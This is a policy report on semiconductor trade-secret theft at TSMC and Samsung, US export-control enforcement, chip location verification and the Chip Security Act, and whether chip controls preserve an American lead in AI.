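In Taiwan, engineers stole manufacturing secrets from TSMC for one of its suppliers. Chen Li-ming left TSMC for the Taiwanese branch of Tokyo Electron, a Japanese chipmaking equipment company. He then asked former colleagues for technical details of TSMC's 2-nanometre process, which did not go into production until late 2025, because he wanted Tokyo Electron to sell TSMC more etching machines for it.

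Domino Theory's *Former TSMC Engineer Gets 10 Years for Chip Secrets Theft* gives the court's account of the theft. In August 2023 Wu Ping-chun opened a secret file on his laptop in a meeting room at TSMC's headquarters, and Chen photographed the screen with his phone, which software that monitors uploads cannot detect. Ko Yi-ping later let him do the same at Ko's home. Another engineer, Chen Wei-chieh, used an unsuspecting colleague's password and sent pictures of files on the 14-angstrom process, the generation after 2 nanometres.

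TSMC detected irregularities and reported them on July 8, 2025. Prosecutors began their main inquiries on July 25 and had three suspects in custody within days. In April 2026 the court sentenced Chen Li-ming to ten years, Chen Wei-chieh to six, Wu to three and Ko to two. It also fined Tokyo Electron's branch NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million), but the branch will not have to pay the fine if it gives TSMC NT$100 million and the treasury NT$50 million (Taipei Times, 2026). In July the Supreme Court rejected appeals by two former TSMC employees (Focus Taiwan, *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*, 2026).

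Tokyo Electron says it found no evidence that the secrets had reached anyone else. By that account, Chen Li-ming was sentenced to ten years for helping a Japanese supplier, while Ding received less than one year after trying to build a rival computing company in China. Taiwan's economy depends on TSMC, and Taiwan's National Security Act treats the most advanced chipmaking processes as "national core key technologies". Prosecutors had to show that the secrets were meant for use outside Taiwan, but not that a hostile government would benefit.

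A case linked to China followed in July 2026, when Taiwanese prosecutors indicted four former TSMC employees (Chen, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case*). One of them, a former deputy manager, allegedly copied 21 confidential documents. Prosecutors say the case grew out of an inquiry into an espionage network allegedly linked to the Chinese military (James, 2026, *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China*). TSMC found the Tokyo Electron leak through its own checks, but investigators seem to have found this one through counterintelligence work.

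### Samsung's memory process

South Korea has the clearest example of a stolen process allegedly becoming a rival's product. In February 2025 a trial court in Seoul sentenced a former Samsung manager to seven years in prison for leaking technology for DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, to the Chinese memory maker CXMT. In December 2025 prosecutors indicted ten more people over a newer generation of the same technology, which Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won (about US$1.1 billion) developing.

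Prosecutors alleged that one engineer had copied hundreds of manufacturing steps by hand before he left Samsung, and that CXMT used the information to become the first Chinese company to mass-produce that class of memory. They estimated that Samsung lost 5 trillion won in sales in 2024 alone. The estimate is uncertain because CXMT also had state funding and its own engineers, and might have reached the same point later without the leak.

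DRAM matters to AI because the high-bandwidth memory beside an AI chip is a stack of DRAM dies. It is also easier to make without extreme ultraviolet machines than a 2-nanometre processor is, and the American company Micron made it that way for several generations. A Chinese factory could therefore use Samsung's recipe with equipment it already had. Export controls on machines protect such a recipe much less than they protect a 2-nanometre process, so keeping the recipe secret matters more.

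South Korea's Industrial Technology Protection Act sets a minimum of three years in prison for leaking a national core technology abroad. Since July 2025, prosecutors have had to show only that the defendant knew the technology would be used abroad. Before then, they had to show that this was the defendant's purpose.

| Offence | Foreign link that prosecutors must prove | Prison term |
|---|---|---|
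| US: theft of trade secrets | None | Up to 10 years |
| US: economic espionage | The thief intended or knew that a foreign government, or a body or agent it controls, would benefit | Up to 15 years |
| Taiwan: core technology for use abroad | The thief intended the secret for use outside Taiwan | 3 to 10 years |
| Taiwan: core technology for a foreign power | The thief acted for China, another foreign power or a body it controls | 5 to 12 years |
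| South Korea: leak of national core technology | The thief knew that someone would use it abroad | At least 3 years |

Ding's plan to build his business in China might have been enough under the Taiwanese offence of use abroad or the South Korean law. The stricter American test protects people who take a job abroad from being treated as spies, a real concern after the failed prosecutions of several academics of Chinese origin under the first Trump administration's China Initiative. But it also makes espionage hard to prove when the thief is an entrepreneur who seeks government money only after the theft.

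### What counterintelligence services do for firms

Counterintelligence services try to discover what foreign spies are looking for and whom they are approaching, and some of that information is useful to companies. In October 2023 the heads of the FBI and its British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand counterparts met technology executives in California to warn them about Chinese espionage. The head of Britain's MI5 said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in the UK online.

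The FBI also gives individual warnings, known as defensive briefings. An agent might tell an executive that a new business partner has links to a foreign intelligence service, or that someone is trying to recruit the company's engineers. The executive does not have to act on the warning. Jensen Huang's relationship with the head of Megaspeed, whom some American officials suspected of ties to Chinese intelligence, is an obvious case for such a briefing. But the government may withhold a warning to protect an investigation, as it may with suspect buyers.

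Such advice might not have stopped Ding. A recruiter had been putting him in touch with Chinese companies since 2021, but there was no sign at the trial that any of his colleagues in China worked for the government. An intelligence service that watches foreign spies could easily miss an ambitious engineer acting on his own.

### What a firm can buy for itself

| Task | Who does it now | Could a firm buy it? |
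|---|---|---|
| Guards, cameras, badges and secure transport | The firm | Yes |
| Access limits and monitoring of staff accounts | The firm | Yes, but careful insiders can evade them |
| Checks on employees and business partners | Mostly the firm | Partly, since private investigators cannot see classified files |
| Warnings about foreign spies | Intelligence services | Partly, since security companies sell some threat reports |
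| Searches and arrests | Police and the FBI | No |
| Criminal prosecution | The state | No, though the firm can sue for damages |
| Sanctions, extradition and diplomatic pressure | The state | No |

Google could lock Ding's laptop remotely, but it could not search his house or take his passport. The FBI did both within a day of receiving the case, using evidence from Google's logs. Prosecutors in Taiwan also relied on what TSMC had already found to make arrests quickly.

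American firms can also sue thieves in federal court for damages and court orders under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. This works best against a competitor with American assets, and much less well against a start-up in Shanghai. Even if the lawsuit succeeds, the rival's engineers still know what they learned from the stolen material.

Spending more on internal security helps up to a point. Google could have restricted its chip documents to fewer people, but Ding needed many of those documents for his job, and engineers work more slowly when they have to request each file. Engineers can also legally take some of what they learn with them when they leave. When Rongshu's chairman asked whether Google's internal library was confidential, Ding replied that the documents were, but that an engineer's knowledge was no longer confidential after he left the job.

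## How governments check where chips are

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is mainly responsible for checking whether chips stay where buyers said they would after they are sold. It has few people to do this.

### The enforcers

In 2024 BIS had roughly 150 special agents, who investigate crimes, and about a dozen export control officers abroad. One officer covered all of South-east Asia and Australasia. In fiscal 2023 the bureau completed about 1,500 end-use checks, in which an official verifies who has received controlled goods and what they are doing with them. The checks also covered goods such as machine tools and aircraft parts, so only some involved chips. If a dozen officers had done all the checks, each would have done two or three a week, but agents visiting from the United States did part of the work. BIS also decides close to 40,000 licence applications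 a year.

The budget of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was $191 million in fiscal 2025, and Congress raised it to $235 million for fiscal 2026. Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud firm under investigation, reportedly spent about twenty times as much on Nvidia hardware. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for fiscal 2027, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026). Avellar and Grunewald doubt that even this would give BIS enough resources, and they also point to its outdated technology. Its workload is growing too, because exporters have needed licences for Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries since November 2026.

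### Licence conditions, end-use checks and seizures

BIS has the most influence over a buyer before the chips are exported, because it can refuse the licence or attach conditions, such as a ban on resale, limits on who may use the chips, or regular reports. Data centres in its Validated End User programme, for example, can receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment, but they must keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

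Avellar and Grunewald point out that the ordinary record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. BIS can look up how many chips exporters have declared for a site over the years, but not how many should be there today. If exporters sent 1,000 servers and an inspector finds 900, the other 100 may have been diverted or lawfully resold.

An end-use check can take place before BIS grants a licence, to confirm that the buyer exists and has a use for the goods, or after delivery, to confirm that it still has them. Both need the host government's consent. In China, the Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits and has sometimes delayed them for a long time. Under a BIS policy in place since October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which stops exporters from using licence exceptions to supply it. After another 60 days, BIS can move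 the buyer to the Entity List. This gives buyers a reason to press their government to allow the visit.

Seizure is the most direct method, but it works only while officials can get to the goods. Exporters have to file shipment details electronically before the goods leave the United States. BIS and customs officers can then compare the filing with the licence, open the crates and hold the goods. Agents stopped 50 H200s this way in the Florida case. But a server shipped from a factory in Taiwan to a buyer in Malaysia never goes through American customs, so seizing it would depend on Taiwanese or Malaysian officials.

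### How a delay shows where a chip is

Location verification can check a chip without anyone visiting it. The best-developed method measures how quickly the chip answers a message, and it works like this:

1. The chipmaker gives every chip its own secret cryptographic key and keeps a matching public key, which can confirm the chip's signature but cannot produce it.
2. A "landmark" server at a known location sends the chip a challenge, which consists of a new random number and the server's signature, and starts a clock.
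3. The chip checks the server's signature, signs the random number with its secret key and sends the result back.
4. The server stops the clock and uses the public key to confirm which chip answered. Nobody could have prepared the answer earlier, because the number is new each time.
5. The server converts the delay into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 km per second, or 200 km per millisecond. The message has to go out and come back, so

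maximum distance = 100 km × delay in milliseconds

Suppose a buyer says its chips are in Johor, and a landmark server in Singapore gets a reply from one of them in 5 milliseconds. The chip must be within 500 km of the server, so it is not in China. A reply from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province at almost 2,000 km from Singapore, would take at least 20 milliseconds, and one from Shenzhen would take at least 26.

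A slow answer reveals less about a chip's location than a fast one, because busy networks and indirect routes also cause delays. If the chip takes 30 milliseconds to answer, it could be anywhere within 3,000 km of the server, a range that includes both Shenzhen and Johor. The server can repeat the challenge hundreds of times and keep the fastest result. One fast answer is enough to clear the chip, while a long series of slow ones justifies an inspection but does not prove a violation.

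The method is less decisive near China. Fuzhou is about 250 km from Taipei, so a server in Taipei would need an answer within 2.5 milliseconds to rule out that the chip is in Fuzhou. Each millisecond the chip spends producing its signature adds 100 km to the maximum distance the server calculates. Landmark servers therefore need to be close to the data centres they check, and Avellar and Grunewald recommend dense networks of these servers near places with a high risk of diversion.

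They also warn that smugglers could use private fibre lines to shorten the delay and make a chip appear closer than it is. This would fool a server that estimates distance from typical internet delays, but no signal can travel faster than light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km per second. Microwave links and some newer cables come close to that speed, so a cautious operator would allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip delay. This puts the chip in Johor within 750 km of Singapore, which still rules out China.

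Stolen keys are a more serious weakness. If smugglers use a computer in Johor to forward each challenge to a chip in Shenzhen, the detour adds at least 26 milliseconds, which reveals that the chip is elsewhere. But if they extract the chip's secret key, the computer in Johor can sign the answers itself while the chip stays in use in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider key extraction the main security problem and expect that chips will need better protection against tampering. A small smuggling ring probably could not extract keys from thousands of chips, though a state laboratory might. Someone who took control of a landmark server could also falsify its measurements.

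Even a genuine response gives only a rough location and does not identify the building or the user, so a chip in Johor passes the test even if a lab in Beijing is renting it. A chip that is switched off or in a crate cannot respond, which leaves the journey from factory to data centre unmonitored, and much of the alleged smuggling took place during that journey. Someone with a list of the chips that should be responding would still notice any that never start.

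The method is cheap. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the firmware (the built-in software that controls the chip) and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run the landmark servers. For $12.5 million, one could buy about 360 AI chips with their servers. Researchers have built a basic version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own, which will reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips.

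### Inspections, cameras and returned chips

Avellar and Grunewald compare this method with five other ways to check a chip's location. The effectiveness and intrusiveness ratings in the table are their own judgements, not trial results.

| Method | Effectiveness | Intrusiveness | How someone could cheat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Low | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | High | Replicas or false labels |
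| Fixed cameras | Medium | Moderate, during installation | Fake video |
| Video walkthrough | Medium | Moderate | Fake video or a staged site |
| Returning chips on request | High | Moderate | Swapped serial numbers |
| Measuring delay | High | Low | Stolen keys or compromised landmark servers |

An on-site inspection starts with the data centre sending its licence, delivery records, a floor plan and a list of serial numbers. The inspectors then compare a random sample of machines with the list. The replicas in the Supermicro case allegedly carried false serial-number stickers, and prosecutors say that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to get the names of the company's representatives in advance, look for tampered labels and check that the machines work. The best way to confirm that a chip is real is to switch it on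 and have it sign a challenge, which a replica can't do because it has no key.

Cameras cost less than repeated visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses fixed cameras in tamper-evident housings to watch nuclear material, and an inspector could monitor server racks similarly. Each camera would digitally sign its footage and be in view of another camera, so that anyone who interfered with one would appear on the other. Software can now generate convincing live video, so one proposal is to add laser scanners that detect movement around the racks, which would force a cheat to fool two independent systems at once.

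In a video walkthrough, an employee carries a camera through the building and follows an auditor's instructions. The auditor might ask to see a particular rack, have a server opened, or read out a code for the employee to write down and hold up. Unexpected requests are hard to meet with a recording, but live video generation may get better at meeting them. A walkthrough is most useful as a quick response to a suspicious result from another method.

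Under the most unusual proposal, BIS would choose chips at random by serial number and give their owner 24 to 48 hours to ship them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. That would be too little time to discreetly retrieve any that had been smuggled to China. Its proponents expect little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, staff replaced about 0.45% a year. The burden could be heavier with Nvidia's newest racks, because several chips share a circuit board and the owner would have to remove the whole board. Embassies would also need secure storage and staff who can recognise a fake.

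BIS could leave much of this work to independent auditors, but it has no system for accrediting them. Supermicro's Taiwan manager allegedly arranged for a "friendly" auditor. If the seller or the data centre chooses and pays the auditor, the auditor has a commercial reason not to find anything. BIS could assign auditors itself and charge the companies for their work.

Nuclear inspections also show the danger of checking only declared sites. In the 1980s the IAEA regularly inspected the facilities Iraq had declared, but it missed a secret weapons programme. A data centre in Malaysia could likewise pass every inspection while its owner sends undeclared chips to China.

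### How many servers to check

Inspectors can check a random sample of servers instead of every one. If 5% of the servers at a large data centre are missing, a randomly chosen server has a 95% chance of being in place, and the chance that *n* random checks find no missing servers is 0.95<sup>n</sup>. This first falls below 5% at *n* = 59, so 59 checks give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing server.

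The number of checks needed depends mainly on the share of servers missing and very little on the size of the site. If 5% are missing, 59 random checks give inspectors a 95% chance of detecting at least one missing server, whether the site is supposed to have 2,000 servers or 200,000. A site with only 100 would need 45 checks. If 1% are missing, inspectors need 299 checks for the same 95% chance.

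The calculation assumes that the inspectors choose the servers and can tell when one is missing. If a good replica fools them half the time, they need 119 checks instead of 59, and if it always fools them, no number of checks is enough. They also need a reliable list to choose from, because the data centre's own list would leave out any server that the operator had removed from it. A server might be missing because it is away for repair, so inspectors should ask about the first missing server before accusing the operator.

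Random sampling would let BIS's small staff monitor many chips by inspecting only a few. No registry of all the AI chips in a country exists yet, but with one, BIS could ask to see 59 chips chosen at random and have a 95% chance of detecting a 5% loss across the country.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, software that customers install to monitor their chips' performance across data centres. It can also indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not elaborate on whether the tool could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

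The tool was optional for customers at first. By December 3, 2026, Huang was telling senators that Nvidia had "developed and deployed" it to help detect and prevent smuggling. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Nvidia also announced that week that it would require "neocloud" customers outside the United States to use the tool, and that the software could track chips for US government audits. Neoclouds are cloud firms that specialise in renting out AI chips, as Megaspeed did.

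The requirement covers an important group of buyers, but Nvidia imposes it by contract and can change it. It also leaves out other customers, including front companies that claim to want servers for their own use. Smugglers are unlikely to run the software after a server reaches China, so Nvidia would have to follow up when a customer's chips stop reporting. Prompt follow-up matters more than the quality of the software, but a seller may hesitate to investigate a large customer. Government audits could push Nvidia to investigate if BIS has the staff to carry them out.

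### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make such checks a legal requirement. Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the bill in the US Congress in May 2025. It gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on exported AI chips. Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, and Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat, led the House version, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Lawmakers had loosened the requirement by then. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) notes that the committee's text gave Commerce a year and let it choose among several methods, including on-site audits.

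The text that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered for the defence bill in June keeps that choice. Commerce can require:

- regular on-site audits or inventories;
- regular statements from an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that it can account for all its chips;
- location checks with a landmark server;
- any other method that Commerce considers good enough to show that a chip has not gone to a forbidden destination.

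Commerce could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, Google might only have to certify that its chips are still in its data centre in Johor, while a Malaysian competitor would have to install location software. The difference would be defensible if American cloud firms divert fewer chips, but it would add to the advantage they already have under the November licensing rule.

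Under the June text, Commerce would report to Congress within 210 days, propose a rule within 270 and issue the final rule within a year. If the bill became law in December 2026, chips might not need these safeguards until December 2027. The rule would have to follow the report's recommendations, so a cautious report could weaken the rule.

The most useful provision may be the one allowing Commerce to keep a record of every exported AI chip, with its location and current user, and to require anyone from the designer to the distributor to supply the information. It has attracted less attention than the tracking technology. With this record, inspectors could draw a proper random sample, and Commerce could notice if two data centres reported the same serial number.

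Rehman objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits when they should be random or at very short notice. The criticism is sound, because an operator that knows the audit date can borrow servers for the day to hide missing ones. But "periodic" does not rule out surprise visits, so Commerce could require them in its regulations. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are too long, but Commerce could act before they expire.

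### The defence bill in December 2026

The Act is now part of the annual defence bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). A senior House Republican released the bill's text on December 8, and Congress had not passed it as of December 9. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that the House could vote within days. The bill would then need the Senate's approval and the President's signature.

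The defence bill includes other chip measures. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The bill would also have the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict more chipmaking equipment, giving them 150 days to bring their controls into line with American ones. Negotiators softened it, so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China but would not face an outright ban.

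The bill has a good chance of passing, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, but Congress can drop individual measures from it. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove a similar measure called the Gain AI Act, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). This time Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved all three measures shortly before Huang's public testimony.

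### Objections from chipmakers, buyers and China

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Foster, a sponsor of the bill, says that Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions, "yeah, of course we can do this," but put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster is the only source for these discussions, but his account fits what Nvidia has since done with Fleet Intelligence. Basic location checks are clearly feasible, but nobody has yet shown that they would withstand a well-funded attempt to cheat them across hundreds of thousands of chips.

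Security is a better objection. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could make American chips and the systems that depend on them less secure. Any software that answers outside messages gives attackers something new to probe, and many data centres deliberately keep their chips off the public internet. Supporters can reply that advanced chips already have keys to prove their identity, and that the new software only has to sign a number. Huizenga's text also does not direct Commerce to require anything that would "meaningfully undermine" a chip's cybersecurity, and a site that cannot accept the software could use audits instead. The registry would also need strong protection, since a list of every AI chip's location would be valuable to foreign spies.

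Buyers also have reason to worry about privacy, since a bank or a foreign ministry may not want an American company, or the US government behind it, to monitor its computers. Measuring delay reveals a chip's general location but nothing about its work. Cameras and inspections reveal much more, and a performance tool like Fleet Intelligence can collect data on how heavily a customer uses its chips. The least intrusive approach would be to measure delay routinely and send inspectors only when something looks wrong. Huizenga's text also directs Commerce to allow for countries whose laws restrict sending data abroad.

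The Chinese government's main concern has been back doors, hidden features that would let an outsider control or spy on a chip. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20 and cited American proposals for chip tracking. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors. A year later Beijing condemned the three measures in the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). China has an interest in opposing tools that would expose smuggling, but any government that depends on a rival's chips would have reason to worry about back doors.

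Chipmakers fear that customers will turn to suppliers that do not track them, such as Huawei. They would probably lose little business while Nvidia's chips are much better and Huawei cannot make enough of its own, but they could lose more as those conditions change. Huizenga's text would let Commerce waive the requirements if foreign chips became a serious competitive threat and its other powers were not enough. Tracking could also increase sales, because the text calls for Commerce to consider looser export controls for chips that have these safeguards. For example, a Malaysian data centre that can prove where its chips are has a stronger case for a licence.

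### Reporting a location or switching off a chip

Some of the fear about back doors comes from confusing location tools with kill switches. A location tool only reports where a chip is, while a kill switch lets someone disable the chip remotely. Geofencing combines the two, so that a chip automatically stops working when it leaves a permitted area.

Errors do far more harm when a tool can switch chips off. If a broken cable causes a location check to fail, someone has to make a phone call. If the same fault triggers a geofence, it could shut down a hospital's computers. An attacker who steals the keys to a reporting system can hide smuggled chips, but one who steals the keys to a kill switch could disable whole data centres, including those of American allies. If a tool only reports that a chip is in Shenzhen, however, the United States still has to blacklist the buyer, stop its supplies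 or prosecute the people involved, and the chip keeps working in the meantime.

Huizenga's text covers reporting and does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, geofencing or any physical change to the hardware. It does not forbid these measures either, and it leaves Commerce's other powers unchanged. Nvidia has described Fleet Intelligence as read-only software that cannot change how a chip operates.

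This will not completely reassure a suspicious buyer, because a chipmaker that can add a location check through its regular firmware updates could technically add a kill switch too. Chipmakers had that ability before anyone proposed the Chip Security Act, and a buyer who installs the updates is trusting the chipmaker either way. Congress could reassure buyers further by explicitly prohibiting remote shutdown, and chipmakers could let independent experts examine the location software before customers install it.

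## Whether the controls protect national security

Governments cite national security to justify licences, prosecutions and chip tracking. Officials use that phrase for at least three aims: keeping American chips from China's armed forces and spy agencies, staying ahead of China in AI, and having something to bargain with. A control can serve one of these aims and fail another.

### Military denial, a lead and leverage

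Denying chips to the Chinese military is very hard, because a military user can do a lot with very few. DeepSeek's V3 model, which anyone can download, has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes, and a single server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of GPU memory. An army can run a capable model to sort intercepted messages on one smuggled server, or on a few Chinese ones. Some servers seem to have reached such users. *AI and the American Dream*, Feith's (2026) testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, cites a Reuters report that Supermicro's buyers included two universities close to the Chinese military, both already on the Entity List.

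A lead in AI depends on how many chips each side has in total, so a few thousand smuggled chips barely affect it. The AI lab Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in developing AI and that their main task is to avoid squandering the advantage they have. Anthropic has a political interest in that conclusion and also a commercial one, because it competes with Chinese labs.

Export controls give the United States bargaining power only if it is prepared to relax them, which a government that puts its lead first would refuse to do. In September 2025 BIS issued an Affiliates Rule, which extended Entity List restrictions to any foreign company at least half owned by a listed one. Beijing threatened to retaliate, and the administration suspended the rule. Feith criticises the suspension for reopening an easy way round the list. But it was part of a truce in which China also suspended new export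 controls on rare earths, the metals used in magnets, electronics and weapons, so it may have been a reasonable trade even though it weakened the US controls.

The rest of the argument is mostly about the lead, since that is what the limits on chip performance and quantity are best suited to protect. It has four premises:

1. The capabilities that the United States fears in Chinese hands depend on large amounts of computing power.
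2. The controls reduce the computing power that China has.
3. Chinese chips will not soon make up the difference.
4. The security gained is worth more than the controls cost, including the risk of provoking China.

### How much a lead in computing power is worth

Labs with more computing power can train larger models, do more experiments and run more copies of their models. This matters for the uses that most worry American officials, such as hacking. Feith cites Anthropic's Mythos model as a warning of how powerful AI hacking could become, and an attacker who wants to probe thousands of networks at once needs to run thousands of copies of a model.

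A large national lead in chips does not guarantee a large lead in AI capability. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, assumes that the United States has five times China's computing power but puts China only three to six months behind. It attributes the small gap to how each country divides its chips among projects. It estimates that Google has about 15% of the world's advanced computing power, OpenAI 5–10% and DeepSeek barely 1%. Capability depends on how much computing power goes into one project, so the Chinese government could match a leading American lab by pooling the country's chips, even if China's total stayed far below that of the United States.

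Growth also shortens the lag. If both sides' computing power grows at the same rate, the time one side needs to reach the other's present level is

lag in years = log(ratio of computing power) ÷ log(yearly growth factor)

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that worldwide AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a side with about a seventh of its rival's computing power is 20 months behind. But engineers also keep finding ways to get the same result from less computing. If they cut the amount needed by two-thirds each year, which is an assumption rather than a measurement, effective growth is about tenfold a year and the lag falls to ten months.

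Estimates of the actual lag are in that range or below it. In April, Chan (2026) told a House committee in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* that the best Chinese models trail by "several months or more". In November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible gap at up to nine months. The gap is much smaller on a narrower measure. In Stanford's index, as quoted on the website *US vs China*, the top American and Chinese models were 2.7 percentage points apart in early 2026, down from at least 17.5 three years earlier. That figure draws on Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, and ordinary questions may not show which model is better at a week-long programming task.

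Chinese labs have narrowed the gap partly by distilling American models, which means sending them huge numbers of questions and training their own models on the answers. Chan calls these campaigns serious but says they do not fully explain China's progress, since Chinese researchers also publish real innovations. Limits on chips do not stop either source of progress.

A lead of a few months can still be valuable. If an American lab has a model that can find software flaws nine months before a Chinese lab has one, software companies have nine months to find and repair those flaws. The lead is worth much less if nobody uses the time, or if national power comes mainly from putting AI into factories, robots and vehicles. Chan argues that Chinese policymakers care more about these uses than about building the most powerful model. Much of this AI runs on small chips that fall well below the control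 thresholds.

### China's share of the world's computing power

Nobody publishes a full inventory of AI chips, and the available estimates count different things.

| Estimate | US share | Chinese share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2025 | About 75% | 15% | Performance of known clusters of GPUs |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | 72% | About 10% | AI computing power delivered since 2022, including chips China makes |
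| Wu Hequan, September 2026 | 46% | 21% | "Global computing capacity" |

The most useful estimate is the October one in *Geopolitics of AI*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through packaging plants in Taiwan, so customs records of the island's exports show roughly which country gets them. In *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*, a Taiwanese news report on the findings, 何 (2026) adds that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China had about 18% of the chips, but they were weaker on average, so its share of the computing power was much lower.

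Epoch AI based its 2025 figure on a list of known clusters that covers only 10–20% of the world total. *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* (Li, 2026) quotes Wu, a Chinese engineering academician. His figure seems to include ordinary servers as well as AI chips, so it is weak evidence of the effect of chip controls.

Customs records can miss smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips in China were equivalent to about 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, and Stanford's index puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents. If the records missed every smuggled chip, China's share of the world total would be about 14% instead of 10%. The records also show where chips are but not who rents them, so the 10% estimate leaves out chips that Chinese companies rent in Malaysian data centres.

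Satellite pictures provide similar evidence. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined Huawei's flagship AI site in Inner Mongolia. The site has up to 286 megawatts of power for AI hardware, as much as a small city uses, but only about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, because its chips do much less computation with each unit of electricity.

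China has far less computing power than the United States, but the controls are only part of the reason. Even without them, Chinese companies would have bought fewer chips than American companies, which have far more money. Chan reports that Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft plan to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth of the AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

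China's past purchases are a rough guide to the effect of the controls. In November 2023 Nvidia said that China and the other places affected by that year's new rules had made up 20–25% of its data-centre revenue. On that basis, the controls may have cut China's share by about half. The effect is probably smaller, because the American spending boom since then would have reduced China's share even without the controls.

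### What Chinese labs say about shortages

Chinese executives have complained for years about access to chips. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem", as quoted in AI Frontiers' *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI* (2025). These complaints are fairly credible, because a lab that wanted Washington to drop the controls would do better to call them useless.

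Moonshot, the Beijing start-up that makes the Kimi models, is the clearest recent case. *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry* (Shen, 2026) reports that the company stopped taking new subscriptions for its Kimi K3 model in July 2026 because it lacked computing power. In November, The Business Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to American chips in overseas data centres. A six-month delay for each new model would be a larger effect than most critics of the controls allow for. But the forecast assumes a complete cut-off, and the November rule still lets unconnected data centres each rent out several hundred chips without a licence.

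A chip shortage in China does not by itself prove that the controls work, because American labs are short of chips too. The think tank CNAS (2026) found that chip production had become a binding constraint on the growth of AI computing everywhere. AI Frontiers cites media reports from 2025 that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle, many of them in badly run data centres built by state-owned companies. China's leading labs could still have been short of chips while provincial data centres left theirs unused.

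### Why China refused chips it could buy

For much of 2025 and 2026, the Chinese government itself kept American chips out. In July 2025, soon after Washington agreed to allow H20 sales again, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to sell China enough to get its developers "addicted to the American technology stack". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) says the remark angered Chinese officials, who told developers not to buy the H20. China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia's chips some weeks later. Beijing then delayed H200 shipments too, and Feith notes that China had received none by April 2026, four months after Trump approved the sales. The first larger shipments arrived that August.

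Chinese companies still seem to want American chips. Moonshot reportedly evaded both American export rules and Chinese import rules to train Kimi K3 on Blackwell chips, a risk it probably would not have taken if domestic chips could replace them. According to Ferreira (2026), in *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3*, the US government says that the company bought Blackwell systems and also rented time on foreign clouds.

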